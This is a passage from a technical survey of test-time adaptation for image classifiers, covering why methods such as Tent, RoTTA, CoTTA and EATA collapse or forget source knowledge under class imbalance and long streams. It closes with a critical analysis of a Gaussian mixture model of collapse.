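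*Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) combined clustered classes with changing corruptions. Its method, RoTTA, reserves an equal share of a memory bank for each predicted class. When the bank is full, RoTTA discards images from over-represented classes first, especially old or high-entropy ones. The normalization layers use running statistics from the bank. A student model learns from a moving-average teacher, with older images given less weight. Compared with the best earlier method, RoTTA reduced average error by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10-C, 5.5 on CIFAR-100-C and 2.2 on DomainNet.

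The table shows Gong and colleagues' comparison, which predates RoTTA. KITTI is driving footage in its natural order, and other researchers had added artificial rain to it.

| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, clustered | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 12.3 |
| New statistics only | 21.6 | 73.4 | 35.4 |
| Running statistics only | 21.7 | 63.6 | 26.3 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 39.6 |
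| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 11.3 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 10.9 |

On KITTI, the improvements from LAME and NOTE were smaller than the variation between runs. The harm from batch statistics was much larger, so the problem isn't limited to artificially ordered benchmarks. NOTE's advantage was clearer on recordings of human movement from body-worn sensors, where its error was 51.0%, compared with 62.6% for the source model and 68.6% with new batch statistics.

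The weakness of balancing a memory by predicted class is that it relies on the same predictions it is meant to keep accurate. If the classifier labels every bicycle "car", the bicycles and cars share the space reserved for cars, and the space reserved for bicycles stays empty.

Later tests also found lower accuracy on ordinary shuffled streams. When Sójka and colleagues used RoTTA's running statistics without any training, accuracy on repeated CIFAR-10-C was 70.7%, compared with 79.1% using fresh batch statistics. The full method's accuracy fell below the source model's over 20 passes of ImageNet-C.

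### Batch, group and layer normalization

Layer normalization, like group normalization, computes its statistics within one image, but over all the channels instead of groups of them. With either, the other images in the batch don't directly affect a prediction. Niu and colleagues used ImageNet-C to compare Tent on networks with batch, group and layer normalization. The source model's accuracy is in brackets.

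| Tent's accuracy (%) | One image at a time | Class-ordered | Mixed corruptions, severity 5 | Mixed corruptions, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 0.1 (18.0) | 2.1 (18.0) | 2.3 (18.0) | 41.1 (39.7) |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 21.5 (30.6) | 22.0 (30.6) | 13.4 (30.6) | 33.1 (54.0) |
| ViT-Base, layer normalization | 47.7 (29.9) | 47.3 (29.9) | 16.5 (29.9) | 70.2 (53.8) |

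The batch-normalized ResNet fails almost completely in the first two columns, while the transformer improves on its source model by more than 17 points. But the transformer differs from the ResNets in much more than its normalization layers, so the two ResNets are a closer comparison. Group normalization prevented only the most extreme failure, and Tent still made the group-normalized ResNet worse than its source model in all four columns.

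Average accuracy also hides collapses on individual corruptions. On the class-ordered stream, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy on fog from 47.4% to 69.3%, but the same network's accuracy collapsed on shot noise, as described earlier.

Batch normalization can even be the safer choice. On severe Gaussian noise with evenly mixed classes, Tent worked well on the batch-normalized ResNet-50 but made the group-normalized one worse than it was before adaptation. This is probably because computing statistics from the test batch removes much of the shift before the first gradient step. Group normalization does not correct for a shift shared by the whole batch in this way, so entropy minimization may start from less reliable predictions. The group-normalized network's collapse coincided with the gradient spike described earlier.

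### Why networks without batch normalization still collapse

Group and layer normalization also have scale and shift parameters, which Tent trains. In the one-channel example, suppose the mean stays fixed at 0 and the camera records only trucks. Most of the values are positive, so each entropy-minimization step tends to raise the shift parameter β, which the layer adds to every image's value. Once β exceeds 1, the average car also has a positive value, so the classifier labels it "truck".

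With batch normalization, centring a truck-only batch leaves about as many values below the boundary as above it, so their effects on β largely cancel. The other two types of layer keep the class signal, which improves the current predictions but also lets β drift in a consistent direction.

Balanced traffic doesn't necessarily reverse this drift. Suppose the network's margin between the truck and car scores is twice the channel value, so the average truck and car have margins of +2 and −2, and ignore the spread of values within each class. In the earlier illustration with one shared offset, entropy minimization corrects a small offset for margins of this size but increases one above 1.62, which corresponds to a β of 0.81. Above that value, β keeps rising even if half the images are cars, whereas a running mean would return to zero.

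In 2026, Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues, in *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, analysed this drift for a layer anywhere in a network. They treated the later layers as approximately linear. Let v_i be the direction in which a change in β raises the score of class i fastest. For one image, an entropy step of size η changes β by

Δβ = η Σ_i p_i (z_i − z̄) v_i

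where z̄ is the average score, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The factor p_i (z_i − z̄) is the earlier entropy push, p_i (log p_i + H), written in terms of scores. If class c dominates the batch's predictions, nearly every step moves β in the direction v_c. Because all images share β, a step of size s in that direction, s v_c, raises the score of class c by s‖v_c‖² and the score of another class k by s(v_k · v_c), even for images of classes that never appeared.

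The paper concludes that class c gains more than any other class unless the directions are perfectly aligned. This conclusion also requires the vectors to have similar lengths. If v_c = (1, 0) and v_k = (2, 1), class k gains twice as much as class c. The analysis therefore explains why β can drift towards the visible classes, but it doesn't prove that this happens in every such stream.

Weerasinghe and colleagues first observed the effect in a small network for handwritten digits. They adapted it with Tent-style updates on noisy images of only the digit 5, then measured its accuracy on all ten digits. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the features of the other digits moved towards those of the 5s. Adaptation on all ten digits stayed stable. The network used batch statistics, so some class information must have survived the centring, unlike in the one-channel example.

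They then ran ImageNet-C streams of 150,000 images drawn evenly from only 100 of the 1,000 classes. Most batches contained many classes, so this tests the statistics less severely than a class-ordered stream does. They measured accuracy on separate images from all 1,000 classes and averaged it over the run. At the highest severity, Tent averaged 23.7% on a batch-normalized ResNet-50, compared with 18.0% for the source model. But Tent's peak accuracy was, on average, 64% higher than its mean over the run, so it lost much of its early gain.

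For a vision transformer, average accuracy was 57.1% and peak accuracy was on average 95% higher. Both figures can be correct only if accuracy fell sharply on some corruptions and stayed fairly stable on others. The transformer doesn't use batch statistics, so its instability must come from the parameters that Tent trains.

To remedy this, the researchers add the logarithm of each class's estimated share to its score before computing the entropy. Suppose the estimated shares are 90% trucks and 10% cars. For an image with a margin of 2 in favour of truck, the push towards truck from minimizing entropy falls from 0.21 to 0.06, because the adjusted prediction is already nearly certain. An image with a margin of 0, which previously produced no push, now produces one of 0.20 towards truck. The adjustment should therefore slow the drift when the classifier is fairly confident about most of the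 visible images, but it could speed up the drift when the classifier is uncertain about many of them.

The adjustment raised Tent's average accuracy on the ResNet-50 to 34.4% and shrank the gap between peak and average from 64% to 5%. On the transformer, average accuracy rose to 59.7% and the gap fell to 1%. These results support the idea that missing classes drive the decline, but they don't isolate the effect of β, because the adjustment changes the gradient for every parameter that Tent trains.

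Accuracy can also fall sharply without missing classes or entropy minimization. Sójka and colleagues ran teacher-student methods for 20 shuffled passes on networks without batch normalization, using learning rates chosen for a single pass. CoTTA reduced the accuracy of a group-normalized ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C from 67.3% to 16.5%, and RoTTA reduced that of a Swin transformer on ImageNet-C from 28.3% to 7.6%. With a frozen teacher, the ResNet reached 61.6% and the Swin transformer 26.5%, so feedback between teacher and student accounts for most of the loss in both cases.

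*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured feature redundancy and feature inequity in group- and layer-normalized networks during adaptation. Redundancy is how strongly the features correlate with each other, and inequity is how strongly an average feature vector favours particular classes. Redundancy stayed stable or fell when adaptation worked, and rose sharply as soon as a network collapsed. Inequity grew unusually fast early in adaptation under severe shift, which makes it the more plausible early warning.

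The researchers then added penalties for both to their 2023 method. On a continual stream with changing class imbalance, this raised the accuracy of a group-normalized ResNet-50 by 21.9 points. They applied the penalties to a stored average for each class instead of individual images, to avoid pushing apart images of the same class. The stored averages also stand in for classes missing from the current batch.

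## How the classifier loses what it learned from source data

Tent and CoTTA compute their losses only on the images in the current batch. If a road camera records only snow for three months, any drop in the classifier's accuracy on clear days doesn't affect the loss.

The damage depends on how far the weights have moved, and in which directions. Let L_S be the loss on labelled source images, θ_0 the source weights and u the total change since adaptation began. Training normally ends near a minimum of L_S, where the gradient is close to zero, so for moderate changes

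L_S(θ_0 + u) ≈ L_S(θ_0) + ½ uᵀHu

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ_0. A small change therefore costs almost nothing, but if the updates keep pointing the same way, twice as many of them do about four times the damage. In some directions L_S has almost no curvature, and the weights can move a long way without harm. The test loss doesn't penalise movement in the harmful ones.

Updates can damage unused features indirectly. Many networks pass each channel through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a channel is below zero for every image in the stream, the gradient for the weights that compute it is zero, so those weights don't change. But the earlier layers feed both this channel and the ones in use. When updates change those layers, the channel receives different inputs, and its weights may no longer detect the same pattern.

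A feature can also lose influence while its own parameters stay fixed. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ramen*, analysed one entropy-minimization step for two classes and a normalization layer just before the output. Let v_h be the normalized value of feature h, and g_h the difference between the two classes' output weights for it. If the features are uncorrelated, a step of size η changes the feature's scale from 1 to

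1 + η g_h² E[p(1 − p) v_h²]

where E is the average over the images. Suppose a network uses a vehicle's outline and the shape of its wheels, and snow hides the wheels, so that the wheel feature is zero in every image. Its scale stays at 1 while the outline's scale grows. If repeated steps raise the outline's scale to 2, the wheels' share of the total falls from a half to a third. Bao and colleagues' own method avoids any build-up by resetting the parameters after each prediction.

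### Training a few parameters or all of them

The usual reason for training only the normalization layers' scale and shift parameters is that freezing the other weights should prevent overfitting and collapse (*MixTTA*, 2026). These layers hold fewer than 0.05% of the parameters in CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder. Maharana and colleagues name the loss of source knowledge as the main drawback of training all the parameters.

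With the filters frozen, each channel keeps computing the same combination of its inputs, but the shift parameter β can still push its output to zero. If β falls to −3 while the scale γ stays at 1, only about one in a thousand normally distributed values remains above zero after the ReLU. Once the channel outputs zero for every image, its gradient is also zero, so further training of γ and β can't easily restore it. When all the weights are trainable, the filters can change too, and restoring γ and β would then no longer recover the feature.

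The number of trainable parameters in a model poorly predicts how much it forgets. *AcTTA* tested models on clean CIFAR-100 images after each of the 15 corruptions in a continual stream. Its proposed method trains the centre and slopes of the activation functions used in place of the ReLU.

| Error on clean images (%) | After corruption 1 | After corruption 8 | After corruption 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
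| New normalization statistics only | 27.7 | 27.6 | 27.5 |
| Tent | 26.7 | 30.8 | 48.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.3 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| AcTTA | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Freezing most of a network isn't enough to preserve what it learned. Tent trains under 1% of the parameters, yet it lost 22 points between the first and last tests. CoTTA trains every weight, and it lost about seven points early on relative to using new statistics alone, but its clean error then stayed level. CoTTA also uses a teacher model and randomly restores source weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training more parameters.

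### What the measures of forgetting miss

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy on clean source images that the model never trained on:

F = A(θ_0) − A(θ_T)

where θ_T is the weights at the end of the stream. This is an average, so gains in some classes can hide losses in others. It also depends on how the test handles normalization and updates. A model that recomputes its statistics on clean images may lose accuracy for that reason alone, and one that keeps training during the test may repair some of the damage before anyone measures it.

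*SloMo-Fast* (2025) extends the idea to earlier conditions in the stream, writing a_{i,j} for the accuracy on condition j after adaptation to a later condition i. Over 15 changes of condition, accuracy on the initial condition kept falling for both Tent and CoTTA, so CoTTA's flat curve in the AcTTA experiment is not a general result.

The negative flip rate counts individual losses. For N images with true labels y_i, source predictions ŷ_i⁰ and adapted predictions ŷ_i, it is

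NFR = (1/N) Σ_i 1(ŷ_i⁰ = y_i and ŷ_i ≠ y_i)

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The adapted model's accuracy equals the source model's accuracy, minus the NFR, plus the share of images that became correct. In the earlier example with 100 vehicles, the source model was right on 60 and adapted model A on 86. If the source model recognised four bicycles and those were A's only new mistakes, the NFR would be 4%, and 30 newly correct images would hide the loss.

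The NFR can't exceed the source model's accuracy. On ImageNet-C, where the source model gets 18.0% of images right, an adapted model that gets all of those images wrong still has an NFR of only 18.0%. Comparing raw NFRs across test sets can therefore mislead.

The effective rank measures how many independent directions the features use. The experimenter stacks the features of n images into a matrix, computes its singular values σ_i, which give the strength of each direction, and converts them to shares p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j. Then

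effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

This is the same effective count as e^H, with directions in place of classes. Four equal singular values give a rank of 4, while the values 13, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2. But if an update swapped the features of cars and trucks, every car and truck would get the wrong label and the rank wouldn't change. A falling rank can also be harmless if the discarded directions carried only noise.

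### Negative flips and effective rank on long streams

In September 2026, Sójka and colleagues applied both measures to the student models in their comparison of moving-average and frozen teachers. They averaged the negative flip rate over AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA and PETAL (a variant of CoTTA with an added penalty based on the source weights). With moving-average teachers, the rate rose in most experiments, but with frozen teachers it showed no upward trend on any test set.

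The rate of forgetting can rise even while adaptation is succeeding. On repeated ImageNet-C, CoTTA misclassified more and more images that the source model had classified correctly, but it corrected far more of the source model's errors.

The researchers measured the effective rank of the student's features every 50 batches, using 150 images spread evenly over the conditions in each stream. In six cases with batches of 64, a method's average accuracy on a repeated test set was below the source model's. The rank dropped sharply, for example by half, in four of these cases and slightly in the other two.

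That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different threshold would have changed which cases it includes. Two of the four large drops came from CoTTA and PETAL on CIFAR-10-C, which averaged 56.0% and 56.3%, just below the source model's 56.5%. AdaContrast on ImageNet-C is not among the six cases because its 18.8% was just above the source model's 18.0%, even though it had reached 34.8% on a single pass.

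Freezing the teacher kept the rank high and the flips steady. Because the researchers intervened on the teacher directly, this is good evidence that feedback through it contributes to both problems, but it doesn't show that the loss of rank caused the errors. A direct test would keep the features diverse while the teacher kept updating. *Adapt in the Wild* comes closer to this with its redundancy penalty, but combines it with a second penalty. Sójka and colleagues compute both of their measures on images from the test stream, so neither measure covers abilities that those images don't require.

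### Clean images after the SCALAR streams

Amar and Lindenbaum did check clean images, after running their teacher-student model on the unbalanced ImageNet-C streams described earlier.

| Error on clean images after the stream (%) | High speed | Medium speed | Low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 76.4 | 25.2 | 17.4 |
| SCALAR, equal class shares | 21.1 | 18.2 | 17.3 |

The 76.4% figure averages the two runs that collapsed, each with a clean error above 95%, and one that didn't. Given the standard deviation of 40.6 points, the collapsed runs must have ended near 100% and the other near 30%. So even the run that didn't collapse had a clean error about nine points higher than the runs with balancing. At medium speed no run collapsed, but clean error was still seven points higher without balancing. At low speed there was almost no difference.

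Accuracy on the stream can hide much of this loss. Amar and Lindenbaum also added SCALAR to Tent on a ResNet-50 and compared a well-chosen learning rate with one 600 times larger. The larger rate raised the average error on corrupted images from 66.5% to 69.8%, but it raised the final error on clean images from 30.9% to 43.3%. Part of the difference may reflect damage late in the stream, which affects the final clean error more than an average over the whole stream.

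Adaptation can also improve a model on clean images. On CIFAR-100-C, the researchers ran SCALAR with different averaging factors for the teacher. A factor of 0.999 raised the clean error from about 17.3% to 25.3%, but a factor of 0.9999, which updates the teacher more slowly, lowered it to 15.9%. The slower teacher also had a lower error on the corrupted stream, 25.6% against 27.1%, so in this case preserving clean accuracy didn't reduce accuracy on the stream.

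### EATA's penalty on important weights

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) drew the field's attention to forgetting with an earlier experiment in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. They adapted a ResNet-50 to severe ImageNet-C corruptions, with and without a reset between corruptions, and tested it on clean ImageNet images after each one. Without resets, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly after the first three corruptions and eventually reached 0%. Forgetting was much milder with resets.

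Every method kept adapting during the clean test, which could have hidden a moderate loss of source knowledge. This makes Tent's failure more striking, because training on clean images didn't restore its accuracy.

Their own method, EATA, adds a penalty to the entropy loss:

R = Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i⁰ is the source value of parameter i, and ω_i measures its importance. To find ω_i, EATA takes Q unlabelled images that resemble the source data, lets the source model label them, and averages the squared gradient of the cross-entropy:

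ω_i = (1/Q) Σ_q (∂L(x_q, ŷ_q)/∂θ_i⁰)²

These averages are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix, a rough substitute for the curvatures in H. If two parameters each move by 0.1, the one with importance 100 adds 1 to the penalty and the one with importance 1 adds 0.01. The model can therefore adapt through parameters that matter little for source images. EATA computes the importances once, before adaptation, and 300 images were enough for stable results.

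With the penalty, clean accuracy stayed close to its original level throughout the stream without resets. Niu and colleagues proposed selecting the 300 images from the test stream with a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but Press and colleagues found that the official code used clean ImageNet validation images, which the rules of test-time adaptation don't allow.

Nor does the penalty guarantee stability on a long stream. In Sójka and colleagues' tests, EATA averaged 79.8% on one pass of CIFAR-10-C and 61.6% over 20. (Amar and Lindenbaum switched the penalty off in all their EATA runs, so the collapses they saw are not evidence against it.)

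### Specialization and damage

A classifier that has adapted to snowy images may score lower on clean ones because its class boundaries have shifted to suit snow. This is harmless specialization if the classifier still has the features it needs for clean images, since the boundaries can shift back, but it is damage if those features are gone. A single test on clean images can't always distinguish the two.

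A classifier can apparently also specialize in some classes without losing much else. When Amar and Lindenbaum ran EATA with slow updates on their 50-class stream, its error fell by seven points between the first and fifth passes. Its clean error ended at 18.3%, about the same as in their stable runs on streams containing every class.

The more informative test is to bring back an earlier condition and measure accuracy. If accuracy returns to its old level immediately, the model has lost nothing that matters for that condition. If it recovers only after further updates, the necessary features probably survived. If it stays low despite those updates, the damage is lasting, at least for that adaptation method.

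The repeated driving scenes in the CoTTA paper were a test of this kind. Each round gave the model 400 images per condition to readjust on. Tent didn't recover in any of the four conditions, and its score fell furthest at night, from 40.2 in the first round to 29.8 in the tenth. CoTTA's scores barely changed, but Wang and colleagues stopped after ten rounds. Sójka and colleagues ran CoTTA through a simulated drive from clear daylight into night 20 times, and at its default learning rate its score declined over the repetitions. It averaged 50.9, compared with 58.4 for the source model and 60.8 for CoTTA with a frozen teacher.

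A model can also adapt for a long time with no visible loss of performance under its original conditions. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) describes two methods that update a walking robot's controller during use. The robot faced increasingly severe changes, including extra mass on its calf, and then returned to undisturbed flat ground, where both adapted controllers immediately matched the original. These methods learn from a critic, a model that estimates how well an action will turn out, so the result may not apply to classifiers that learn from their own labels.

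Protecting source knowledge has a drawback when the source model is poor. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* points out that severe corruption can make the source model a bad reference, and that resetting to it may erase useful adaptation. On repeated ImageNet-C, for example, CoTTA was less accurate with a frozen teacher.

### From lost features to wrong pseudo-labels

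Forgetting contributes to error accumulation because the network uses its features to produce pseudo-labels. For example, the network that used outlines and wheels might see a large, boxy car on a clear day. The outline adds 1 to the margin in favour of "truck", and the wheels subtract 1.5. With both scales at 1, the margin is −0.5 and the network correctly labels the image "car". After the snow has raised the outline's scale to 2, the margin for the same image is +0.5 and the network wrongly labels it "truck".

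The next entropy step makes this worse by increasing the margin in favor of whichever class already scores higher. It raises the scale of the outline and lowers the scale of the wheels, the feature that was giving the right answer. Before the snow, the same image would have had the opposite effect on both scales. The wheels had previously lost only relative weight, but now their own weight starts to fall too, which makes the same mistake more likely on the next boxy car.

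There is some observational support for such a loop. *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that once a model begins to forget the source data, it also adapts less well to new data. Its proposed method trains added layers and leaves the original network untouched, and it stayed stable on a long stream where Tent declined. In the AcTTA experiment, Tent's error on the final corruption was 57.3%, compared with 42.4% for the source model, by which point its clean error had also soared. But wrong pseudo-labels could have caused both the forgetting and the poor adaptation, so the correlation doesn't establish which came first. (A linear-regression analysis by Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, also finds that repeated self-training progressively forgets the signal.)

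CoTTA intervenes more directly by randomly restoring some weights to their source values. Wang and colleagues tested it with and without restoration on CIFAR-10-C, and restoration cut the average error from 17.4% to 16.2%. It made almost no difference on the first three corruptions but lowered the error on each of the other twelve, by 1.6 points on average. This is what one would expect if a gradual loss of source knowledge was hurting later predictions. However, restoration also removes the effects of wrong updates, whether or not those updates had damaged any feature.

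On shorter runs, however, EATA's penalty did not reduce the average error. When the model was reset before each ImageNet-C corruption, the error was 51.9% without the penalty and 52.2% with it. Yet the penalty made accuracy on clean images much higher after adaptation to Gaussian noise, where the researchers compared it directly. Over a single corruption, then, the model could forget a good deal about clean images without doing worse on the stream.

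On longer streams, restoring source weights can help or hurt, depending on the data. Sójka and colleagues varied the share of weights that CoTTA restores after each update, over 20 passes. Restoring 10% raised accuracy from 52.7% to 73.1% on CIFAR-10-C but cut it from 54.5% to 26.9% on DomainNet-126.

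## A Gaussian mixture model that predicts collapse

In a deep network, wrong labels, skewed class shares and lost features tend to appear together, so experiments rarely show which causes the others. A model with only a few parameters is easier to follow. Hoang and colleagues published one at NeurIPS in 2024, with proofs about how it collapses. The data in each of its two classes follow a bell curve on a single axis, and a classifier repeatedly re-estimates both curves from the labels it assigns.

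### The stream and the classifier

Every input is one number x, such as a measurement that tends to be low for cars (class 0) and high for trucks (class 1). The inputs follow a Gaussian mixture:

P(x, y) = p_y N(x; μ_y, σ_y²)

Here p_0 and p_1 are the two classes' shares of the stream, and N(x; μ, σ²) is the normal density with mean μ and variance σ². In the paper's numerical example, μ_0 = 0, μ_1 = 2, both variances are 1, and each class makes up half of the stream.

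The classifier stores an estimated mean μ̂_y and variance σ̂_y² for each class. It labels x with the class whose estimated curve is higher there, which treats the classes as equally common. It starts with the true values, so in the numerical case the boundary starts at 1, halfway between the means. At that boundary 84% of the labels are right, which is the most any rule could achieve because the curves overlap.

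After labelling new inputs, the classifier updates the estimates for each class that it predicted:

μ̂_y ← (1 − α) μ̂_y + α (average of the inputs labelled y)

The variances follow a similar rule. The update rate α is 0.05 in the numerical case. It corresponds to 1 − m in CoTTA's formula, so the model is a moving-average teacher whose student is the latest average. If the classifier never predicts a class, that class keeps its old estimates.

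### The error rate

Left alone, this classifier stays accurate. To make it fail, Hoang and colleagues intercept its labels and change some correct "truck" labels to "car". The changed labels stand in for the mistakes that a severe shift, or a batch with few classes, causes in a real system. They measure the mistakes by

ε_t = Pr(true class is 1 | predicted class is 0)

The paper calls ε the false negative rate, but its standard name is the false omission rate. The false negative rate is the share of trucks that the classifier labels "car", whereas ε is the share of "car" labels that belong to trucks. Suppose the stream has 50 cars and 50 trucks, and the classifier's only mistakes are labeling ten trucks "car". The false negative rate is 10/50, or 20%, while ε is 10/60, or about 17%. If the classifier labels everything "car", the false negative rate is 100% but ε is only 50%, the share of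 trucks in the stream. This is why the paper gives p_1 as the highest possible rate.

The proofs also assume that a "truck" label is never wrong, and that the trucks labelled "car" have the same mean as trucks overall. The average input labelled "car" is then (1 − ε)μ_0 + εμ_1, and the average input labelled "truck" is μ_1. The estimate for trucks therefore stays correct, and only the estimate for cars drifts.

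### The two lemmas

Collapse has the missing-class definition given earlier. In symbols, a model collapses if there is a set S of classes for which

Pr(Y_t ∈ S) > 0 but Pr(Ŷ_t ∈ S) → 0

where Y_t is the true class and Ŷ_t the predicted one. The paper's main text takes the limit as t approaches some finite step τ, and its appendix takes it as t goes to infinity. Since t counts whole steps, only the appendix's version has its ordinary mathematical meaning.

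Write p̂_0 and p̂_1 for the shares of inputs that the classifier labels 0 and 1. Lemma 1 states that, on a stream with constant class shares,

p̂_1 → 0 if and only if ε_t → p_1

The proof computes the average of all inputs in two ways, once by true class and once by predicted class, and sets the results equal. This gives

p̂_0 = p_0 / (1 − ε)

Counting gives the same formula. Since "truck" labels are never wrong, every car is labelled "car", and cars make up a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs with that label. Cars are therefore (1 − ε)p̂_0 of the stream, which must equal p_0. If the two classes are equally common, 55.6% of the labels are "car" when ε is 0.1, and all of them are when ε is 0.5.

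The lemma needs the assumption about "truck" labels. If a classifier assigned labels by coin toss, half of the inputs it labelled "car" would be trucks, so ε would equal p_1, but it would still label half of all inputs "truck". In general, an ε of p_1 shows only that the label "car" carries no information about the true class.

Lemma 2 describes the estimated curve for class 0 after a collapse. It converges to

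N(p_0μ_0 + p_1μ_1, p_0σ_0² + p_1σ_1² + p_0p_1(μ_0 − μ_1)²)

The idea of the proof is that once every input has label 0, μ̂_0 becomes a moving average of the entire stream. After t more steps, the old estimate has weight (1 − α)^t, which shrinks toward zero, and the stream's mean has the rest. The same argument works for the variance, whose last term comes from the gap between the two class means. In the numerical example, the mean is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 and the variance is ½ + ½ + ¼ × 4 = 2, so the collapsed curve is N(1, 2).

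Hoang and colleagues write that this curve covers the whole data distribution. The curve has the right mean and variance but not exactly the right shape, because a mixture of two separate normal curves is not itself normal. With batches of ten, the estimated mean would also keep fluctuating around 1, typically by about 0.07 per step.

### The theorem

The theorem follows the distance from the estimated car mean to the true truck mean, d_t = |E[μ̂_0,t] − μ_1|. It states that

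d_t − d_{t−1} ≤ α p_0 ( |μ_0 − μ_1| − d_{t−1} / (1 − ε_t) )

The researchers prove the bound by taking the expected value of the update rule. A step changes μ̂_0 only if the predicted class is 0, which has probability p̂_0, and then moves it on average a fraction α of the way towards (1 − ε)μ_0 + εμ_1. Substituting p_0/(1 − ε) for p̂_0 and subtracting μ_1 from both sides gives an exact equation for the new gap. Applying the triangle inequality, |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|, then gives the bound.

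In the numerical case the bound is exact, because the estimated mean starts at μ_0 and never passes μ_1, so both terms have the same sign. The right-hand side is zero when

d = (1 − ε) |μ_0 − μ_1|

The estimated mean moves towards the trucks when the distance is above this value and back when it is below. For any constant ε, the distance therefore settles at this value instead of shrinking indefinitely.

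With an ε of 0.1 and a starting distance of 2, the first step changes the distance by 0.025 × (2 − 2/0.9), or about −0.0056. Later steps are smaller because each closes 2.8% of the remaining gap to 1.8. Half of the gap is gone after about 25 steps, and the estimated mean converges to 0.2. The table gives the limiting values for several constant error rates.

| ε held at | Inputs labelled 0 | Class-1 inputs missed | Resting mean μ̂_0 | Resting variance σ̂_0² | Distance to μ_1 |
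|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 11% | 0.2 | 1.36 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 43% | 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |

Only the last row shows a collapse. In the others, the estimated car curve is shifted and too wide, but the classifier still predicts both classes. To get from the second row to the last, ε itself has to rise. If it rose from 0.1 to 0.5 by 0.001 per step, the estimated mean would follow closely, and the distance after the 400 steps would be about 1.04.

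### What each factor does

Hoang and colleagues conclude that four factors contribute to collapse: the class shares, the gap between the class means, the update rate and the error rate. These factors play very different roles in the formula.

The update rate α changes only the speed of the drift, because the resting distance does not depend on it. Running 600 steps at 0.05 has about the same effect as running 30,000 steps at 0.001, a usual rate for a moving-average teacher. With batches of 64, 30,000 steps would be nearly 13 passes through CIFAR-10-C, which may explain why a single pass can look safe. The estimate stops moving only when α is zero, which freezes the teacher. Frozen-teacher experiments by Sójka and colleagues are consistent with this. They dispute a suggestion in the survey by Maharana and colleagues that the teacher-student design inherently prevents collapse.

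The class shares determine how high the error rate can go before the classifier collapses. If 90% of the vehicles are cars, an ε of 0.1 means that every truck is labelled "car", which is a complete collapse. The estimated car curve is then N(0.2, 1.36), the same as in the second row of the table, where the classes are equally common and the classifier still finds 89% of the trucks. You therefore can't tell whether one class has vanished just from how far another estimated class has moved. This is a weakness in principle for any alarm based on distance alone, including the divergence signal in PeTTA, the adaptation method the researchers built on this theory.

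The gap between the means matters least in the formula. Halving it halves every distance but leaves p̂_0 unchanged, so the classifier collapses at the same ε. The researchers still say that closer classes are at higher risk. They are probably right, because closer curves overlap more and the classifier makes more mistakes, but this reason is not part of the theorem. With equal classes and unit variances, the classifier mislabels 2% of inputs when the means are 4 apart, 16% when they are 2 apart and 31% when they are 1 apart.

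### The corollary

The corollary is meant to turn the theorem into a condition for collapse. It says that the classifier collapses if, over some run of steps ending at τ,

p_1 ≥ ε_t > 1 − d_{t−1} / |μ_0 − μ_1|

The right-hand inequality is the theorem's condition for the distance to shrink, but meeting it isn't enough for a collapse. With ε fixed at 0.1, for example, the inequality requires a distance above 1.8. The distance starts at 2 and approaches 1.8 without reaching it, so the condition holds at every step, yet the classifier still labels 44% of the inputs "truck".

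The paper rules this case out by adding, after the corollary, that the error rates never decrease and that their limit is p_1. But by Lemma 1, an error rate that tends to p_1 is equivalent to a collapse. The added sentence therefore makes the corollary true by assuming its conclusion, and without that sentence the corollary is false.

According to the appendix, if the inequality holds, the distance shrinks and ε is guaranteed to increase. The theorem does imply that the distance shrinks, but nothing in the derivation shows that ε increases, because the equations use ε to calculate the distance, not the other way around.

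### The simulation

Hoang and colleagues also ran the classifier on 6,000 simulated inputs, in 600 batches of ten, using the same means, variances and update rate as in the numerical case. In every batch, they flipped a random 10% of the correct "truck" labels to "car". They then measured how often the classifier predicted each class on 2,000 separate inputs.

The share of "car" predictions and ε both rose over the run, and the two estimated curves merged into a single curve with the parameters given by Lemma 2. An identical classifier without the flips remained accurate.

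This result goes beyond the theorem, because the proofs leave out the feedback from parameters to errors. If the flips were the only errors, ε would stay at 1/11, or 0.09, and the estimated mean would settle at 0.18. In the simulation the classifier also makes mistakes, and these can grow. At the start, with the boundary at 1, it misses 16% of the trucks, and the flips bring this to 24%, which makes ε about 0.22. The mislabelled trucks pull the estimated car mean upwards, and the boundary moves up with it, so more trucks fall on the wrong side.

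A further calculation, not from the paper, suggests that this feedback may not be sufficient either. With very large batches and the same 10% of flips, the estimates stop changing when the boundary is at about 1.33, 62% of inputs have the label "car" and ε is about 0.26. As the truck curve loses its lowest members, it moves away from the boundary and becomes narrower, and together these changes stop the boundary from advancing. The collapse in the simulation may therefore have depended on the small batches. When only four inputs in a batch have the label "truck", their average squared deviation from their own mean understates the variance by a quarter. This makes the estimated truck curve too narrow, so even fewer inputs get the label "truck" in the next batch. Repeating the simulation with batches of 1,000 would be a simple test of this.

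In the paper's figure, the simulated distance agrees with the theoretical curve. The researchers chose the error rates behind that curve to satisfy the corollary, so the agreement supports the theory's link between error rates and distance but doesn't explain why the errors rise.

### Merging classes on CIFAR-10-C

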